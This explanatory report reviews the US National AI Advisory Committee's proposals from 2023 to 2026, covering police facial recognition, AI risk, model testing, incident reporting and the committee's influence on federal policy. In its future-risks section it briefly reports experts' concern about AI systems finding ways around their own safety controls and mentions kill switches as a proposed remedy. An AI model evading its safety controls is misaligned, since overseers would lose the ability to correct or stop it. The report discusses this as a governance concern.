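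| Question | Stricter option | Looser option | Other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve its use? | The state legislature, by law | Nobody, but police inform local government first | Local government, in advance |
| For which crimes? | Serious offenses | Any offense that allows an arrest | None |
| How much does a match count as grounds for suspicion? | Not at all | As much as an anonymous tip | Not at all unless field tests show consistent performance |
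| May police search private image databases? | No | Yes | Yes, if the company meets security standards |

The subcommittee proposed some safeguards without offering alternatives. Police would buy only systems that had shown high accuracy across demographic groups in NIST's tests, log the reason for every search and tell defendants about any search made in their case. The subcommittee deferred consideration of surveillance, such as scanning a crowd or tracking someone from place to place.

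According to the draft, a slight majority of members preferred private databases, which can include photographs taken from the internet, to police mug shots, because mug shots mainly cover people with previous arrests. Most members also accepted using real-time facial recognition to find leads, partly because of briefings from the Miami and New York police. At least one member feared that urgency would lead officers to misjudge a match or escalate an encounter.

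The case for stricter limits is that disclosure comes too late to prevent harm and accuracy testing doesn't address surveillance. A public report does not undo a wrongful arrest, and a more accurate system is also better at identifying everyone at a protest. Some members worried that even using many cameras to search for missing children would set a precedent for mass surveillance and put the equipment for it in place.

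Supporters of regulated use had a strong counterargument that a ban would also prevent police from identifying a trafficking victim or clearing an innocent suspect. In a 2022 Pew survey that the subcommittee cited, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be a good idea and 27% thought it would be a bad one. These points support allowing some use, but they do not resolve the objection about protests. The rules on surveillance mattered most for that objection, and the subcommittee had not written them.

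The draft did not become a recommendation in the following six months. NIST's catalog, which covers papers up to 21 January 2025, does not list a facial recognition framework. Even an approved version would have needed grants or new laws to reach most police, because the President does not run the country's more than 17,500 state and local law enforcement agencies.

### Future risks and present harms

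The committee also had to decide how much attention to give dangers that had not yet appeared. Its AI futures group held a hearing on 3 August 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, told the group in *NAIAC written statement* (2023) that misuse of AI could directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years.

In October 2023, NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* summarized the experts' concerns, which included criminals misusing AI, systems finding ways around their own safety controls, growing inequality, and AI that helps people make biological weapons. The committee observed that many catastrophic risks were extreme versions of more ordinary ones. It also listed remedies that experts had suggested, including licenses for some AI systems, outside verification and "kill switches", but did not formally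 recommend any of them.

The members separated near-term risks, such as discrimination and invasive surveillance, from long-term ones, such as a superintelligent system acting against human values. Near-term risks had already caused harm, while the experts disagreed about how likely the long-term risks were and when they might arise. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a two-sentence statement from the same month, said more pointedly that arguments about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or crowd out AI's benefits.

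The committee did not add the opposite warning, that present harms should not crowd out preparation for future ones. Starting with present harms made sense because people were already suffering them and regulators had laws they could enforce. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting, since even a small chance of an enormous harm can justify spending now, especially if the safeguards take years to develop. In its *NAIAC Public Comment*, submitted in October 2023, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy reminded members that Congress had asked for their advice on progress toward artificial general intelligence and that leading companies were trying to build it quickly.

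### Testing models and defining safety

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, but these covered only models more powerful than any then available. NAIAC's *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023) addressed the models the commitments left out. Older and smaller models could still help people find dangerous information, expose private data or produce falsehoods in large quantities, and the committee's members thought nobody outside a few companies knew how serious these risks were.

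The committee's advice depended on who controlled the model. If a company kept control, the government should encourage it to extend its voluntary commitments to independent testing and share what it learned. Open-source models were harder to deal with because anyone can alter them and remove their safeguards, so a test of the original may not apply to a later version. The companies with the most testing experience faced legal and technical obstacles to working on such models, and universities, which could work on them more easily, had less experience. The committee wanted NIST to bring companies and universities together to build shared testing tools. It also noted that open models benefit small companies and individuals.

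A second October paper, NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), proposed a rapid response team for AI. The team would record incidents and weaknesses, test models and coordinate the response to threats. It was patterned on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Defense Department's research agency set up in the 1980s to deal with attacks on computer networks. The Commerce Department would be the lead sponsor. An existing federally funded research center would house the team so that it could start quickly and handle both company secrets and classified information.

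The following month the government launched the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed many possible tasks for it, including creating a framework for auditing AI and helping organizations adopt the AI RMF.

After hearing from 15 experts, the committee discussed the institute's purpose more fully in *AI Safety* (2024). It advised the institute to cover immediate and distant risks, simple and advanced systems, and technical failures and effects on society. It mainly argued that safety depends on how people use a system as well as on the model. A language model can work as designed and still write a convincing message for a fraudster. Yet in one review, 86% of the evaluations of generative AI tested only what the systems could do, not how people interacted with them or how they affected society. The committee therefore asked for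 more money for research on those effects.

Haven, O'Sullivan and Montgomery all contributed to this paper, so members who had started from concerns about rights and those who had started from concerns about risk could agree on a broad definition of safety. The paper's weakness was that the committee did not recommend what the institute should study first, even though an agency with a limited budget cannot study everything from biased benefits software to chemical weapons equally well. The committee did describe the evidence for catastrophic risks in the spring of 2024 as "for now, largely speculative".

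### Reporting harm after release

Tests before release cannot reveal every problem with an AI system, because some appear only when people use it in a particular setting. In November 2023, the committee recommended adverse event reporting to improve monitoring of emerging risks. Health care and transportation have long used this kind of reporting. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, including committee member Daniel Ho, later made a fuller case for a reporting system for AI.

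Suppose a hospital's AI note-taking tool writes down the wrong dose of a drug. A nurse notices and files a report on a standard form, giving the product, setting, error and any injury. The body that runs the reporting system checks the report and compares it with others. If several hospitals have had the same problem, it can warn other users, ask the developer for a correction and pass serious cases to a regulator. Later reports help show whether the correction worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that insurers could use the information to estimate risks.

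Such reports can uncover a problem but cannot show how common it is, since many people never report problems and how often the tool worked properly may be unknown. Cost need not be a major obstacle. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a government can start small and expand without a large new agency.

Persuading companies to take part is harder. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits and favored a narrower system for critical incidents. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, replied that a company could use its participation as evidence that it had acted responsibly. That would help only companies that also fixed the problems they reported.

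In its December 2023 advice on the AI Safety Institute, the committee suggested exploring a "safe harbor" for sharing information about adverse events. This legal protection would encourage companies to report such events. But if it also kept the reports out of court, injured people could lose evidence they needed to get the redress that Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale had called for.

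## Whether the advice changed federal policy, from 2023 to 2026

In the year and a half after the Year One Report, the federal government did much of what the committee had asked for. Agencies appointed Chief AI Officers, the National Science Foundation opened a trial version of the NAIRR, and OMB set rules for agencies' use of AI. The committee may have shaped these policies, since the White House had its proposals five months before President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Or the members may have endorsed what Congress, officials and earlier panels had already planned, and little might have changed without them.

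A policy that resembles the committee's advice may or may not have resulted from it. An official document crediting the committee would be much better evidence of influence, as would an unusual detail that the committee proposed first and officials later adopted.

### The committee's own claims

In an impact summary from May 2024, NAIAC wrote that Biden's order had "operationalized" many of its recommendations, and listed eight. They were Chief AI Officers, a White House AI council, use of the AI RMF across agencies, the NAIRR, easier immigration for AI experts, recruitment of AI staff, an international framework for managing risk, and partnerships to build AI models for science, energy and national security.

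The committee did not name an official or document that credited it with any of these, and some are too broad to test for its influence. Almost any administration would want to recruit AI experts and work with allies. On immigration, Biden could tell agencies to simplify visa processing but could not raise the annual limit. The White House council matched a specific proposal more closely, but the committee had wanted a council for all emerging technologies, perhaps under the Vice President. Biden created one for AI alone and put his deputy chief of staff for policy in charge.

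The members also issued a statement in November 2023 strongly supporting the order and OMB's accompanying draft memo as important first steps toward trustworthy AI. They would have welcomed the order whether or not its ideas came from them. The statement may still have helped Biden by putting technology executives and a labor representative publicly behind the policy.

### Chief AI Officers and the risk framework

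The strongest evidence of the committee's influence is the creation of Chief AI Officers. The government followed the sequence the committee had suggested, an executive order and then an OMB memo. Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the OMB director's memo known as M-24-10, then gave agencies 60 days to name an officer. It made the officers responsible for coordinating AI use, managing its risks and keeping the AI inventory. As the committee had proposed, an agency could give the job to an existing chief technology or information officer.

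But the idea had other sources. Young based the memo on Biden's order and two acts of Congress, one of which had required OMB to issue such guidance since 2020. An order from Trump's first term had given agency officials some of the duties that Chief AI Officers now took over. Some agencies already had a Chief AI Officer, and Young told them to check whether that person needed more authority.

OMB also explained its choices in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to 208 public submissions on the draft. Some commenters wanted agencies to stop combining the chief AI officer's job with another post once they could set up separate AI offices. OMB continued to allow the combination because agencies differed so much in size, budget and expertise. It did not cite the committee's advice on this point. The committee may well have helped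 make the idea acceptable, but the documents do not show that it caused the decision.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, marks OMB's memo M-24-10 as defunct. The memo that replaced it in April 2025, M-25-21, kept the post of Chief AI Officer.

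The committee's claim about the AI RMF was less accurate. Biden told OMB to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, drawing on the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Young made those practices compulsory, but the AI RMF stayed largely optional. For example, some commenters wanted agencies to name the official responsible for each part of their compliance plans. OMB encouraged agencies to record this internally, in line with the AI RMF, but declined to require it.

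The committee had asked for a one-year trial of the framework in at least three agencies. OMB issued binding rules for the whole government ten months after the Year One Report, before any agency could have finished such a trial. The rules were stricter than the committee's main proposal and, because they used the Blueprint, closer to what Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale had wanted. The framework has remained federal policy under Trump, though the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

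### Computing power, inventories and incident reports

The idea for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) predated the committee's advice. The law that created the committee also created the task force whose plan for the resource the committee endorsed. Biden's order required the National Science Foundation to start a pilot within 90 days, and the foundation did so in January 2024, using computing power and data contributed by agencies and companies.

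The committee's support may have helped the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), particularly because it came from members whose companies sell computing power, but the plan for the NAIRR would have existed without that support. The Trump administration endorsed the NAIRR in its AI Action Plan, and the National Science Foundation later invited proposals for a center to run it long term.

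The committee's advice on the AI use case inventory was more original, but its effect is harder to trace. In February 2024, the committee recommended narrowing the exceptions for sensitive law enforcement information and common commercial products. OMB had already stopped taking comments on its draft memo, and it issued the final version a month later. The final memo required agencies that left uses out of the public inventory to publish totals instead, including how many of those uses affected rights or safety.

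That was part of what the committee wanted. However, an agency could withhold a use if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. Young left the inventory's detailed scope, including how to treat commercial products, to later instructions. OMB attributed its changes to the public comments. M-25-21 kept the yearly inventory, which the committee had hoped to expand.

Adverse event reporting has made the least progress. The committee recommended it in November 2023, but Biden's order had already directed the health department to develop a way to record clinical errors caused by AI and to plan a central database of incidents. The committee wanted reporting in many more fields, and Gailmard and colleagues were still arguing for it in 2025.

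States have since acted on part of the problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A nurse who finds that an AI note-taking tool has recorded the wrong dose would still need another way to report it.

### How other advisory bodies compared

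The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, had several advantages over the committee. Its 15 members advised both the President and Congress on a narrower subject and had a substantial full-time staff. The commission accompanied its recommendations with draft legislative text that members of Congress could put straight into a bill. It closed in October 2021, as planned, but its ideas, including the proposal for a digital service academy, reappeared in the committee's work.

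The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology covers all of science but is closer to the White House than NAIAC. In the 2023 order, Biden asked the council for a report on how AI could help research address major social and global problems, and the council delivered it in April 2024. NAIAC published two papers on AI and science the following month, so both panels were advising the President on similar questions.

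Biden's order also led to the Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Its specific task was protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids, and in November 2024 the department published a framework developed with the board. Some members could apply that advice in their own companies without waiting for the government. But the board depended on the department, which ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025. NAIAC had fewer resources than the commission and less access than the council, but Congress had made it permanent.

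### Proposals for the second Trump administration

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump revoked Biden's order, the committee approved ten sets of proposals for the new administration. According to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*, Vogel praised the administration's early attention to AI and said the proposals were meant to start a dialogue. Two weeks later, the law firm Akin Gump still called the report a draft in *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025).

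*NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump* presented the committee's work as a continuation of Trump's first term. Its footnotes linked worker training and research funding to his 2019 order on American leadership in AI, and better government use of AI to two 2020 orders, one on trustworthy AI and one on hiring federal staff for their skills. This was a sensible way to approach a President who had just revoked his predecessor's policy, and it was mostly fair, since the order on trustworthy AI had also called for protecting privacy and civil rights. But the members credited Trump with signing the law that created the committee, when he had vetoed the defense bill that contained it.

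| Focus area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Workforce | A summit with state and local governments, and simpler help for displaced workers |
| Awareness and literacy | A national campaign on the basics of AI |
| Education | A version of the AI RMF for schools, and events to develop teaching tools |
| Science | A funding strategy across the research agencies |
| Health | A subcommittee on patient data and a task force on health technology |
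| Government | A fully staffed Initiative Office and shared testing of AI models for agencies |
| Small businesses and nonprofits | A task force led by the Small Business Administration |
| Governance | More money for the AI Safety Institute, and closer alignment with other countries |
| AI for the American people | A public consultation and one ambitious project to meet a need that companies neglect |
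| Law enforcement | A White House task force on threats to personal digital safety |

The health proposals were the newest part, because the committee had never devoted a recommendation paper to health care. One was for a federal subcommittee to work out how researchers could safely use records that follow patients over time and between providers. They might compare how thousands of similar patients responded to different treatments, then publish a protocol that any hospital could use without paying for a license. The committee acknowledged the legal, ethical and privacy problems but left them to the subcommittee, so it did not say whether patients would have to consent.

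The other health proposal addressed paperwork. The committee cited an estimate that excess administration costs the health system more than $100 billion. It wanted a federal task force to measure these costs and test AI in areas such as prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. The government could try changes first in the large insurance programs and hospitals it runs. A faster system could also refuse treatment sooner, but the committee did not propose a way to measure wrongful refusals.

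In its law enforcement recommendations, the committee turned from police use of AI to criminal use. It proposed a task force that would spend up to a year assessing threats such as identity theft, scams, blackmail and stalking, and then consider remedies, including ways to trace the origin of online material, controls on tools that make fake nude images, and help for victims. The committee warned the task force to guard against limits on free speech and excessive criminal penalties. It did not repeat its earlier recommendations on public rules for police tools or on field tests.

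The committee also repeated several earlier proposals, which suggests that the government had not carried them out in the 20 months since the Year One Report. It again asked for staff for the Initiative Office, a task force to help smaller organizations, a multilateral research institute and promotion of the AI RMF abroad. These requests help balance the committee's 2024 impact summary, which listed only successes.

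The White House is not known to have replied to the report. In February 2025 it asked for public comment on AI priorities, much as the committee had suggested, but this was for an AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered five days before the committee voted. In April he signed an order on AI education that set up a White House task force and a national student competition. These resembled the committee's ideas on literacy and schools, but were not distinctive enough to be traced to them.

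The administration departed from the committee's advice on safety and international cooperation. The committee had hoped the United States would use the Paris AI summit in February to propose a network for sharing AI skills and resources with poorer regions. Vice President JD Vance instead used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation, and the United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

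The committee had also argued that the AI Safety Institute's budget of about $10 million was far too small. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, the center has 17 tasks under the AI Action Plan and tests advanced models with companies that participate voluntarily. The federal testing that the committee supported has therefore continued, though its stated purpose now emphasizes safety less.

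### A committee without scheduled meetings

The terms of the original members who were still serving ended in April 2025. That month, NIST sought members for the committee and nine other existing advisory bodies in its *Request for Nominations for Members to Serve* (2025). NIST added in a later bulletin that members might be asked for advice on subjects in the AI Action Plan, including infrastructure and international security. The agency was still inviting nominations in July 2026.

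No new appointments or reappointments are publicly known. NIST gives out the members' names only on request, so the committee may have members whom the government has not announced. But the delay has been longer than in the first round, when the Commerce Department named members about six months after nominations closed. By July 2026, 15 months had passed since the April 2025 notice.

NIST filed the committee's current charter on 13 September 2024, and it lasts four years unless officials end or renew it earlier. The charter calls for at least two meetings a year. The last publicly known meeting was on 28 January 2025, and if the committee did not meet again that year, it fell short of the minimum.

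Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* reported that the administration ended 150 other advisory committees at science agencies in 2025, according to a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The White House called the panels it had dissolved redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. Those closures are not evidence that NAIAC has closed, and NIST's continued search for members suggests it has not. The government may be leaving the committee idle on purpose, or it may not have finished choosing members.

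Officials have also assigned questions within the committee's mandate to other bodies. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, which must assess where the technology is heading and report by January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. In October 2026 a new White House task force on AI held its first meeting. Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said the task force had set up a study of AI risks, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

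The task force gave that study to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of AI models. Congress had already asked NAIAC to advise on safety, security and accountability. With few or no active members, NAIAC could hardly have done the work within the task force's 120 days, but the White House had had since April 2025 to fill the seats.

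Congress may reconsider NAIAC's role. In January 2026 a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, at a hearing on the AI Action Plan. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) described the hearing as partly a preparation for reauthorizing the National AI Initiative Act, the law under which NAIAC exists.
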